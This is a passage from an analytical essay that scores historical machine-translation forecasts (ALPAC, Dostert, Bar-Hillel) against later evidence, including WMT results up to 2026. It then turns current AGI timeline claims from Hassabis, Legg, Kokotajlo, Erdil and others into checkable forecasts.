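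### What happened to the projects

If ALPAC had ended all American funding, projects should have closed soon after November 1966. The table gives the dates for seven projects. The last row comes from Troike and the rest from Hutchins.

| Project | What happened |
|---|---|
| University of Washington | Ended in 1962 |
| University of Michigan | Ended in 1962 |
| Georgetown University | No funding after 1963 |
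| Harvard University | Ended in 1964 |
| Wayne State University | Continued until 1972 |
| University of Texas | Continued until 1975; resumed in 1978 with money from the German company Siemens |
| A later project at Berkeley | Curtailed in 1975 for lack of funds |

Four of the seven groups had ended or lost their funding before the report appeared, including the two behind the boldest forecasts of the late 1950s. The other three were still active in the 1970s. The Air Force also paid for a new study, in which 20 consultants considered whether fully automatic high-quality translation (FAHQT) was feasible. The study, *Feasibility Study on Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Lehmann and Stachowitz, 1971), recommended more support for MT research.

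The government also kept using MT. Titus reported in 1967 that two of IBM's translation machines were still running in government service. By 1976, according to Troike, the systems at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base, where the Foreign Technology Division worked, were producing thousands of usable translations a year. Both systems ultimately derived from Georgetown's program. The Air Force had therefore replaced the IBM system that ALPAC examined with another MT system, despite ALPAC's advice to rely on human translators.

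Some readers were satisfied with rough output. Troike says that scientists at Oak Ridge and at Euratom, the European atomic energy agency, chose MT over human translation. ALPAC had found that two attempts to give analysts unedited output were unsatisfactory. Both reports may be right, because a physicist reading about a familiar experiment can guess more of the meaning than an analyst who covers many subjects.

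American funding therefore did decline, but the claim that all of it stopped in 1966 is false. Troike wrote that the report led to the "virtual elimination" of government support for MT research, and Hutchins agrees that it ended substantial funding. The report also damaged the field's reputation. Hutchins recalls that for years an interest in MT was "almost shameful", and in 1984 a conference panel was still discussing whether there might be another ALPAC.

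Research continued abroad. In Moscow, the Central Research Institute for Patent Information had been developing a system to translate American patents into Russian since 1964, and Josselson described it as operational in 1971. Euratom ran Georgetown's system in Italy. Canada, which has two official languages, supported work on English-to-French translation in Montreal. Hutchins says that Europe and Japan made progress while the United States neglected the field. These governments and companies had to deal with several languages, so ALPAC's argument that most science was already in English mattered less to them.

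Hutchins dates the American government's renewed interest in MT to the early 1990s. He connects it with a 1992 American report on MT in Japan and with new funding from the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency. This suggests that foreign progress helped persuade the government to fund MT, as Soviet progress had in 1956, though he doesn't show how much the report influenced the decision.

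### Whether the cuts delayed machine translation

Lehmann, a linguist who led the Texas group, thought it absurd to abandon a technology because its early versions had failed. He said that if a surgeon's new heart pump did not work immediately, doctors would keep experimenting rather than shelve it and return to theory. Titus agreed that twelve years was too soon to give up on MT.

Their argument is strongest if researchers had promising experiments left to do. Troike doubted that they had, even though he was asking for MT funding to resume. He thought ALPAC's verdict was too harsh but called the funding cut "timely", because the existing programs had largely exhausted what the computers and linguistics of the day could offer. By 1976 he thought computing and linguistics had advanced enough to try again, and he regretted that Berkeley's attempt had run out of money.

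Lehmann and Stachowitz had been more optimistic in 1971. They reported that computers no longer posed a serious problem and that the remaining difficulty was language itself. They said quality translations were achievable in the near future, the same undated promise researchers had made in the 1950s. Their study was not independent of the dispute either, since Lehmann ran an MT project and Pankowicz supervised the study for the Air Force.

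Experience abroad is also evidence against the idea that low American funding delayed FAHQT for long. Soviet, European, Canadian and Japanese researchers did not depend on the American agencies that ALPAC advised, yet none achieved FAHQT while American funding was low. The comparison is imperfect, because some of them had worse computers and all might have learned from a larger American effort. But if a lack of American funding had been the main obstacle, well-supported groups elsewhere should have come closer.

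The methods that eventually worked also needed better computers and much larger collections of text, and MT budgets had little influence on either. ALPAC found that spending on language processing had played a "distinctly minor role" in advances in computer hardware, so cutting that spending could hardly have slowed them much.

The cuts probably did little harm in the late 1960s, when several large projects had already closed and nobody had a convincing new method. They are more likely to have done harm from the mid-1970s, when Troike saw new possibilities and Berkeley could not pay to pursue them. They probably held back useful translation for particular subjects and languages, where existing methods could still have improved. That delay could plausibly have been several years, but no one can measure it from the surviving evidence.

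## Scoring the optimists and the sceptics

Nobody specified a test for Dostert's forecast in 1954, so anyone who scores it has to choose one afterwards. Critics and defenders can pick tests that suit their own view, making Dostert look foolish or nearly right. It is fairer to use several tests and judge the sceptics by the same ones.

The delay ratio is the time an event actually took divided by the time forecast. A forecast that comes true on time has a ratio of 1. Dostert's main estimate was five years, so an event in 1964, ten years after his forecast, gives a ratio of 10 ÷ 5 = 2. The ratios below use whole calendar years, and misdating an event by one year changes them by only 0.2.

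### From rough output to free websites

The most lenient criterion is that people regularly use rough output. Hutchins reports that Georgetown's system was installed by Euratom in Italy in 1963 and by the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1964. The Air Force's system, whose output was post-edited, also went into full operation in 1964.

A stricter criterion is routine translation of one narrow kind of text with little human help. In 1976 the Météo system, built at the University of Montreal, began translating Canadian weather forecasts from English into French. Weather forecasts suit a computer because they use a small vocabulary and few sentence patterns. A French textile institute had introduced a system called TITUS in 1970, but it handled only abstracts that people had written in a restricted language.

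The Montreal group then tried to translate aviation manuals, but it could not handle their complex noun phrases (like "fuel tank pressure relief valve"), and the project ended in 1981. This failure suggests that a new field could need new research as well as the new dictionary Dostert had expected.

A third criterion is that anyone can translate any text for free. Babelfish opened to the public in 1997 and Google Translate in 2006. Both gave quick, rough results.

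Hand-written rules were enough for every step up to and including Babelfish, which ran on Systran, a commercial descendant of Georgetown's program. The later steps needed programs that learn from examples. Around 1989 a group at IBM gave its Candide program the debates of the Canadian parliament in English and French. The program matched passages with their translations and calculated the probability that a word in one language corresponded to a word in the other. If "maison" often appears in the French where "house" appears in the English, and rarely elsewhere, the program can infer without a hand-written rule that the two probably correspond.

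To translate a French sentence *f*, such a system looks for the English sentence *e* with the highest value of P(*e*) × P(*f* | *e*). P(*e*) is how likely *e* is as an English sentence, and P(*f* | *e*) is how likely *f* is as its French translation. This resembles Weaver's idea of treating a foreign text as English in code. Almost half of the phrases Candide translated were acceptable, which surprised most researchers. According to Hutchins, statistical methods dominated the field by 2014, helped by large text collections and free software.

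Neural networks then replaced the tables of probabilities. Training adjusts a network's millions of numerical weights until it predicts human translations well. The network can use a whole sentence or document as context, while the statistical systems worked mostly with short phrases. Large language models learn from general text as well as translations.

### Parity with human translators

In March 2018 researchers at Microsoft announced that their neural system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. Other researchers disputed this within months. Samuel Läubli and colleagues asked professional translators to compare the system's output with human translations. Those who saw single sentences had no clear preference on accuracy, but those who saw whole articles preferred the human versions. Antonio Toral and colleagues pointed out that part of the test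 text had been translated from English, which made it easier to translate back. The human translations were better on text originally written in Chinese.

Later evaluations suggest that Microsoft's claim was several years early. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs the field's main annual comparison. *REBEAL* (2026) reports that human translations ranked first in five of six WMT language pairs in 2022 and 2023. In 2024, four human translations across three comparisons ranked second, sixth, eighth and ninth.

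By then the test had become too easy. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) found that the best system for each language in 2024 almost always scored between 90 and 100 out of 100. The organisers therefore used a method from that paper to select harder texts for 2025. They also addressed both objections from 2018 by using texts in their original language and having judges work with whole documents.

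*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. For most languages, professional annotators marked the errors in each passage and then scored it from 0 to 100. The table covers nine of the 15 language pairs that had a commissioned human translation, and compares that translation with the best system's.

| Language pair | Human translation | Best system |
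|---|---|---|
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 |
| English to Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 |

Human translations came first or tied for first in six of the 15 pairs, and a machine beat them in the other nine. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model, matched or beat the human translation in ten.

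These scores are imperfect because the annotators made mistakes and the human translations varied in quality. A researcher with translation experience checked the Serbian annotations and found correct passages marked as errors and non-existent words left unmarked. After the researcher re-annotated 40 documents, Gemini still scored clearly higher than the human translation, which was about level with the next two systems. *REBEAL* reports that 19% to 87% of the human-translated passages in the 2022–2024 data had at least one error, depending on the language pair. A system that beats the translation WMT commissioned therefore may not beat a good translator.

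Bar-Hillel's standard for fully automatic high-quality translation was an average qualified translator rather than a good one. Computers had met that standard by 2025 for several language pairs and for the kinds of text that WMT tests.

### Machine translation in 2026

The 2026 results look better for people. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) analysed WMT's published scores for 44 systems, counting the human translations as systems. Translations people made from scratch had the highest average score.

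This is weaker evidence of a reversal than it seems. The human translations covered only six of the 16 language pairs. WMT had tested four of those six in 2025, and human translators had won three of them (Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese). Annotators also judged different systems on different documents, so the overall ranking is only a rough guide.

The test had also changed. Many of the 2026 documents were transcripts of videos or came with screenshots, and annotators judged the translations against the video or picture. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 88.6 on text-only documents and 74.7 on the others. In a smaller sample, people translating from scratch scored about 83 on spoken material and about 84 on everything else. *North Small Translate* (2026), which describes a translation model from Cohere, says that an extended version of the 2024 test is mostly "solved" by the best systems and is much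 easier than the 2026 test.

The ranking also depends on who does the scoring. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an AI judge that gave post-edited translations an average rank of 1.3 and translations from scratch an average rank of 13.3, but human judges ranked translation from scratch first. The AI judge may have penalised translators for freer wording.

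Machine translation is still much worse for some languages. In the 2025 test, Anthropic's Claude 4 scored 88.8 translating from Czech into German but 47.8 from English into Icelandic. Kocmi and colleagues consider the Maasai translations largely unusable, and many systems wrote Swahili instead. Even the human translation into Maasai scored below 10, so we can't tell from this result how far machines are behind people. For Egyptian Arabic, GPT-4.1 nearly matched the human translation, but several systems wrote standard Arabic and scored below 5.

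There is less evidence about high-stakes texts. WMT chose subjects that annotators could judge without specialist knowledge, such as news, social media and fiction, so it did not test contracts, patents or medical records. In separate tests in 2025, the best systems still had trouble with specialist terms, unusual input and grammatical gender in some languages. WMT's human translations also may not be checked as thoroughly as sworn translations, so beating them doesn't show that a machine could replace a sworn translator. Nor does it show that a machine can translate a chemistry paper, which is closer to what Dostert had in mind.

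Translators now do much of their work on machine drafts. Hutchins noticed this in 2014, along with less hostility to the technology. WMT (2026) told participants in its quality-scoring task that any reference translations would be machine output that people had edited or software had selected.

It is less clear how much the editing adds. In the analysis by Kanojia and colleagues, post-edited translations ranked second when all documents were weighted equally, but eighth, behind six of the competing systems, when all passages were. They contained fewer errors per passage than translations from scratch (0.81 against 1.22) but slightly more major ones (0.36 against 0.30), perhaps because editors fix small slips but miss some serious mistakes in fluent text. These figures measure the quality of translators' work, not how many translators have jobs or what they earn.

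### How late Dostert's forecast was

| Criterion | Year met | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Rough output in regular use at Euratom | 1963 | 1.8 |
| The same at Oak Ridge and the US Air Force | 1964 | 2.0 |
| Routine translation of weather forecasts | 1976 | 4.4 |
| Free online translation (Babelfish) | 1997 | 8.6 |
| Free online translation (Google Translate) | 2006 | 10.4 |
| Claimed parity on Chinese news | 2018 | 12.8 |
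| Machines ahead of professional translators in most language pairs tested | 2025 | 14.2 |
| As good as a translator in every language and subject | Not by 2026 | More than 14.4 |

Dostert was therefore wrong by a factor of about 2 or about 14, depending on how we interpret his promise. Using his optimistic figure of three years would make every ratio two thirds larger.

None of these criteria quite fits his words, "important functional areas of several languages". The systems of 1964 handled one language pair, and weather forecasts are only one area. The commercial systems of the 1980s are probably the best match. Hutchins describes how the European Communities bought Systran for English and French in 1976 and then for most of their other languages. Xerox used it to translate technical manuals from English into French, German, Italian, Spanish, Portuguese and Scandinavian languages, and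 almost eliminated post-editing by restricting the vocabulary and grammar of the English. A date in the 1980s gives a delay ratio between 5.2 and 7.

That range is a judgement, and a stricter reader could reject Xerox because its writers adapted their English to the machine. But the range fits the forecast better than either end of the table. Giving Dostert a ratio of 14 would penalise him for missing literary translation or parity with professionals, neither of which he promised. A ratio of 2 would be too lenient, because he described the 1954 output as "authentic, and clear", and the output of 1964 was neither.

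### ALPAC by the same criteria

ALPAC wrote in 1966 that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". If "useful" means as good as a translator, ALPAC was right for more than half a century. If it means good enough for routine work in one narrow field, ALPAC was right for ten years, until the Météo system. If rough output counts as useful, the statement was already false, because scientists at Oak Ridge and Euratom were choosing to use rough machine translations.

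The criterion that makes Dostert's forecast look best therefore makes ALPAC look worst. Anyone who cites Oak Ridge to show that Dostert was only five years late also has to accept that ALPAC overlooked a useful technology. Crediting ALPAC with foresight requires a standard of quality that Dostert's forecast didn't mention.

ALPAC wrote in 1966 that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation. "Predictable" holds up better than "immediate", since nobody then could have said when the field would get the computers and text collections it lacked. Neither ALPAC nor Yngve, whose cautious forecast to Congress in 1960 proved right, claimed that machine translation was impossible.

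### Bar-Hillel's mixed record

Bar-Hillel was right about the methods of 1960. Researchers kept writing rules by hand for another thirty years, with much better computers and linguistics, and never achieved fully automatic high-quality translation (FAHQT). The largest attempt, the European Communities' Eurotra project, ended with no prospect of a working system.

Bar-Hillel was wrong that no imaginable program could work out which kind of pen held John's toy box. His sentence is no longer a fair test, because textbooks have repeated it for decades and the answer is probably in the training data of any model trained on public text. The 2025 results are better evidence. Whole documents contain many words that can only be understood with knowledge of the world, and a program that regularly chose the wrong meaning could not have outscored professional translators. These programs learned enough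 of that knowledge from patterns in text, without being given the "universal encyclopedia" that Bar-Hillel ridiculed.

Bar-Hillel came close to foreseeing this. In the same 1960 survey, he doubted that machines unable to learn "in a sophisticated sense of this word" would ever consistently translate well. He expected the MIT group would have to study learning machines if it kept FAHQT as its goal. He was right, but two years later he wrongly concluded that learning machines were hopeless too.

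He made a similar mistake about statistics. In his survey, he complained that researchers were wasting time counting words, a habit he traced to an earlier fashion for the statistical theory of communication. He particularly criticised groups such as RAND's, which distrusted existing grammar books and derived their own rules from a collection of texts. He argued that existing grammars already rested on far more text than these groups could collect.

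This was a good argument in 1960, when such collections were tiny, but it stopped working once computers could store more text than any grammarian could read. Bar-Hillel presented it as a general warning about statistics, though it applied only to small samples.

His objection to letting a machine choose the most frequent translation has lasted better. He feared that smooth output would hide mistakes, and in 2026 automatic scoring programs gave high scores to fluent translations that were wrong. Kanojia and colleagues used such programs to pick the best of up to 26 machine translations for each of 3,277 documents, and about 145 of the translations picked were in the wrong language. For Kazakh, the programs picked fluent Russian for 51 of 198 documents. Shy-hunyuan-MT, which was trained using similar scoring programs, came first in 15 of 16 language pairs in WMT's automatic ranking for 2025,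 but human judges placed it much lower.

Bar-Hillel's one optimistic forecast did badly. In 1959 he predicted that machine translation with post-editing would be competitive within two or three years. If we date that to the European Communities' purchase of Systran in 1976, it took 17 years, a delay ratio between 5.7 and 8.5. That is no better than Dostert's ratio on the fairest reading. Bar-Hillel could reply that the groups never pooled their knowledge as he had required, but almost any failed forecast has some condition that people didn't meet.

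Bar-Hillel wrote in *Some Reflections on the Present Outlook for High-Quality Machine Translation* (1971) that trying to make machines translate as well as a good human translator had "led to a dead end". He thought a machine would have to understand a text, including who wrote it, for whom, and what the readers already knew, and that an adequate theory of these things was unlikely soon. He described the field accurately, but he assumed that researchers needed the theory before they could build the machine, and they eventually built it without one. He also expected progress to come from separate strategies for each language, but in 2025 a single general model was the best or joint best machine translator in 14 of 16 language pairs.

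In the same paper, Bar-Hillel admitted that he had used "high quality" in "a much too absolute sense", and that quality depends on who is using a translation and for what. He recommended testing every program on its users, and called the user "the first and final judge". This matters for scoring his 1960 claim, because by that standard he would have had to say which users FAHQT was impossible for.

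### Verdicts on the early forecasts

| Forecaster | Forecast | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Weaver, 1949 | Imperfect translation attainable, perfect translation not | Right so far, but undated |
| Bar-Hillel, 1951 | No accurate unaided translation in the foreseeable future | Right |
| Bar-Hillel, 1953 | "Substantial achievements" by 1963 | Too vague to score |
| Dostert, 1954 | Translation in important areas by 1959 | Wrong; delay ratio probably between 5 and 7 |
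| Hurd, 1954 | A computer designed for translating by 1959 | About five years late, if the Air Force's system counts |
| Probably Dostert, 1954 | About 100 rules for 20,000 words | Wrong; Georgetown abandoned the design |
| Reifler, 1957 | A device that reads whole pages by 1959 | Wrong; the Air Force still used typists in the mid-1960s |
| Lukjanow's subgroup, 1959 | FAHQT from Russian in the near future | Wrong |
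| Bar-Hillel, 1959 | Competitive post-editing after two or three years' effort | Wrong; delay ratio of about 6 or more |
| Yngve, 1960 | Nothing competitive with human work in the next few years | Right |
| Borel, 1960 | Solutions would come | Right, but undated |
| Air Force programme, 1960 | Combined equipment by fall 1961 | More than two years late |
| Bar-Hillel, 1962 | Complete automation "wholly utopian" | Wrong for several languages and many kinds of text |
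| ALPAC, 1966 | No immediate prospect of useful translation | Right about high quality, wrong about rough output |
| Yngve, 1966 | The date is anybody's guess | Reasonable, but impossible to score |
| Lehmann and Stachowitz, 1971 | Quality translation in the near future | Right for weather forecasts, wrong in general |

Every forecast of success by a particular date was too early, whether an optimist or a sceptic made it. Forecasts of failure in the next few years did much better, but they were also easier to get right. Someone who knew nothing about translation could have answered "not in the next five years" every January from 1954 and been right about parity with professional translators for more than sixty years. That person would have given the same answer in January 2024, when it was about to be wrong.

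## Putting today's AI timeline claims in checkable form

Most of the AI timeline claims of 2026 haven't reached their deadlines, so there is still time to give each one the agreed test that Dostert's forecast lacked.

### Hassabis, Legg and other short forecasts

In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years, or between October 2028 and October 2029. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In June he had said three to five years, give or take a year, according to the Chinese news report *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (澎湃新闻, 2026). The near end of his range is now about eight months earlier, and the far end about twenty months earlier.

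Hassabis has also proposed an "Einstein Test", which would train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and then check whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. This is more specific than most tests, but it doesn't match his definition. Almost no human could pass it, so a system could equal most people at everything and still fail, while one that passed might be unable to do an ordinary office job.

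Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, uses a less demanding definition. His "minimal AGI" can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. To qualify, a system would have to pass a broad set of these tasks, and then teams of people with full access to it would have to search for months without finding a weakness. Frontier Voices' *Shane Legg* says he gave the 50% estimate in a December 2025 interview and first gave the same estimate in 2009. On 25 November 2026, according to the news site Digg, he put the chance before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%.

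Legg may be less optimistic than Hassabis, even though he sounds more so. Hassabis's AGI is closer to what Legg calls full AGI, which includes exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. In the 2025 interview, Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. If minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, full AGI would follow between 2030 and 2033, after Hassabis's range ends.

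Other short-timeline forecasts predict different things. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in January 2025 that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" (quoted in Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*). Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government will arrive within a year unless development slows down, according to Patel's summary of his view in *Paul Christiano* (2026). In October 2026, the investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his *State of AI Report* with "AGI 2027", without defining AGI.

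### How one model arrives at its dates

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, publishes a quantitative model and revises it several times a year. One milestone in the model is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

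The August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, includes a version that anyone can work through by hand. It starts from coding uplift, the number of times faster that engineers work with AI than without it. The forecasters assume that the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles at a steady rate. If uplift is now *u*, an Automated Coder corresponds to *U*, and the doubling time is *d*, the wait is:

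*d* × log₂[(*U* − 1) ÷ (*u* − 1)]

Kokotajlo's estimates were *u* = 2, *U* = 20 and *d* = 5 months. These give a wait of 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which ends in May 2028.

The present uplift is uncertain. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 in an April survey, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value, based on a study by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, and that value would delay the date until spring 2030. Critics can at least name the number they would change, which nobody could do with Dostert's forecast of "five, perhaps three years".

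Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a much bigger revision on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. All the forecasters now think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

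They also give a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks and be able to automate all white-collar work. They published quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors. Three months earlier, even the fastest version of their model gave the acceleration they now infer a probability of less than 4%, and they haven't determined which part of the model was wrong.

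These forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. In the August revision, the group admits that it had been unclear about this, and that some forecasters had ignored possible slowdowns while the documentation implied that they had accounted for them. Earlier versions are therefore hard to compare exactly with later ones. If governments or companies did slow AI down, nobody could score the new forecasts unless the forecasters had already defined "substantial".

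### Longer forecasts

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, records his main reason for doubting the shortest timelines. Kokotajlo expects a feedback loop in which better AI does better AI research, even with a fixed supply of computing power and data. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence that this loop would continue for long, and puts the chance of it happening in the next three years at 10–20%. He still expects AI in 2027 to be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

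FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that helped produce the timeline for *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's best-known scenario, predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long as the project's own forecasters expected. In October 2025 it cited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in support of a slower timeline. When asked about the bottlenecks, Karpathy answered, "Actually making it work." Coding agents are the first step in the scenario, so a long delay in making them work would postpone the steps that depend on them.

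Panels and surveys also give later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* presents the eighth round of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI experts and "superforecasters", generalists with strong forecasting records. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, gives the panel's median for AGI as 2050. In this forecast, AGI means a system that outperforms the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person.

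*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the latest large survey of AI researchers produced a median forecast of 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence", while prediction markets and models based on computing power point to the 2030s. The researchers answered in 2023, so their median is three years old.

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues asked experienced workers to judge AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from paid work. The paper predicts that, if recent trends continue, AI will complete most such tasks to a minimally sufficient standard 88–97% of the time by 2030.

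| Speaker | Date | Target | Deadline or probability | Hedges | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | January 2025 | Better than almost all people at almost all things | 2026 or 2027 | "Broadly" | Runs Anthropic |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years | No probability given | Runs Google DeepMind and a drug company that uses AI |
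| Benaich | October 2026 | AGI, undefined | 2027 | None | Investor |
| Legg | November 2026 | Minimal AGI | Over 50% before 2028; estimate 65% | Estimate is provisional | Co-founded DeepMind |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government | One in three within a year | No slowdown | On OpenAI's board; wants a pause in algorithmic progress |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 | No slowdown; possible errors | Want AI development paused or slowed |
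| The same | November 2026 | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | The same | The same |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | 10–20% for a rapid feedback loop within three years | Works at Google DeepMind |
| FutureSearch | 2025 | Superhuman coders | About three times as long as the AI Futures Project expected | None recorded | Forecasting company |
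| LEAP | April–May 2026 | Better than the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks | Median 2050 | Limit on cost | Mixed panel |
| Surveyed AI researchers | 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 | Science continues undisrupted | Work in the field |
| Mertens and colleagues | 2026 | Most text-based work tasks | 88–97% success by 2030 | Recent trends persist | University researchers |

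The interests in the last column don't all favour short timelines. A company raising money benefits if AGI seems close, and so does a group that wants governments to intervene quickly. Erdil's longer timeline suits his employer, which a pause would hurt.

### Different events under similar names

AI could match human cognition, automate AI research or replace most paid work, and any of these could happen years before the others. A company could automate its AI research while hospitals and building sites changed little. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, yet calls it "totally wrong" to think a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) explains that current models lack basic learning abilities that people use in their jobs.

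Automating AI research doesn't guarantee a sudden acceleration either. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The researchers broadly agreed that AI would gradually become able to develop AI, but disagreed about what would happen next. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that six years' worth of progress would soon happen in two, while superforecasters gave 8%.

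Small changes in wording can also shift a forecast by decades. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for machines that could do every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes the 69-year gap to the time needed for economic deployment. But under the definitions published by AI Impacts, which ran the survey, both questions are only about what machines could do, not whether employers would use them. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close, so at least part of the gap must come from how people reacted to the questions.

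Forecasts can also use the same name for different targets. In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the median forecast for "high-level machine intelligence" was 2030, 17 years earlier than the surveyed researchers' median. But that questionnaire asked only about cognitive tasks, and its definition didn't require machines to be cheaper than people. The respondents were different too, so we can't tell how much of the 17-year gap is real disagreement.

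One way to compare claims is to ask whether one event would imply another. An AI that beat top experts at virtually all tasks could almost certainly do what most people can, which is Legg's standard for minimal AGI. Expert-beating AI therefore can't be much more likely than minimal AGI by any given date. So Legg's 65% for minimal AGI before 2028 is compatible with Erdil's roughly 20% for expert-beating AI before 2029, even though the two seem to disagree.

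Comparing forecasts of the same event also narrows the dispute between Erdil and Kokotajlo. Their headline dates, 2040 and 2027, refer to different events. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. That is still a real disagreement, but both think the event is likely enough to need a plan.

### Rewriting "AGI 2027"

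Benaich's "AGI 2027" is a good claim to practise on because he grades his predictions every year. He will presumably grade this one in autumn 2027, before the year is over. Lee points out that nobody can say how Benaich should grade it without a definition of AGI.

The first step is to choose one event. "AGI" suggests matching human cognition rather than automating research or replacing workers, and *A Definition of AGI* (2025) provides a standard, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The test can then borrow real work tasks and experienced graders from Mertens and colleagues, the cost limit from LEAP, and the search for weaknesses from Legg. One possible version is:

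> There is a 60% chance that an AI system on public sale by 31 December 2027 will pass both parts of this test. First, an independent panel draws 500 computer-based tasks at random from the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Experienced workers grade the system's work alongside other people's, without knowing which is which. They must accept the system's work at least as often as the people's, and it must cost no more than five times as much. Second, a team must search for three months without finding an ordinary mental task that most well-educated adults can do but the system usually fails.

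Benaich gave no probability, so the 60% stands in for "more likely than not". LEAP's standard of beating the top 10% of experts is a harder test, so a forecast that used it should have a lower probability.

The claim would count as a miss if the first system to pass went on sale in February 2028, or if passing required several separate systems. It would also miss if a system did well on the 500 tasks but the team found that it usually lost track of who was speaking in a meeting. Benaich's own rule is to grade a prediction on all its conditions. A company's secret system wouldn't count because outsiders couldn't test it, though someone worried about dangerous AI might want a version of the claim that included it. If a government ban on training prevented such a system, the claim would still miss, since "AGI 2027" included no exception for a ban.

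A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 60% chance of success scores 0.16 if it succeeds and 0.36 if it fails. At 90%, the scores are 0.01 and 0.81, so a more confident forecast scores better when it is right and much worse when it is wrong.

The test would be expensive, and people could still argue about what counts as an ordinary mental task. Simpler questions avoid these problems. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes one from LEAP about when self-driving cars will account for 20% of American ride-hailing trips. Anyone with the trip figures could settle it, but we would learn little about AGI from the answer. Erdil's predictions about video games and laundry are more useful, because they concern general abilities and we will know by the end of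 2027 whether they came true.

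## Comparing 1954 with 2026, feature by feature

The failure of early machine translation can guide a forecaster only where the conditions behind it still hold. Some clearly do in 2026, while others have changed almost completely. Depending on the feature, the comparison should make a forecaster expect AI milestones later, expect them earlier, or be less sure of any date.

### Interested forecasters and loose targets

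Most of the early dates forecast for MT came from people predicting the success of their own systems. Several of the shortest AI timelines also come from people who run or invest in AI companies, and far more money is at stake. Dostert wanted research grants, while Anthropic recently sold shares to the public in an offering that Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes as a blockbuster.

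Outsiders can check more than they could in 1959, when Lukjanow's subgroup kept its program secret and chose its own test texts. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR see internal data and interview staff. But Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't see most of the reasons for METR's conclusions. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other AI developers.

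METR evaluates what companies tell it rather than simply repeating it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report and judged the report's staff survey to be weak evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was small and people answer such questions inaccurately.

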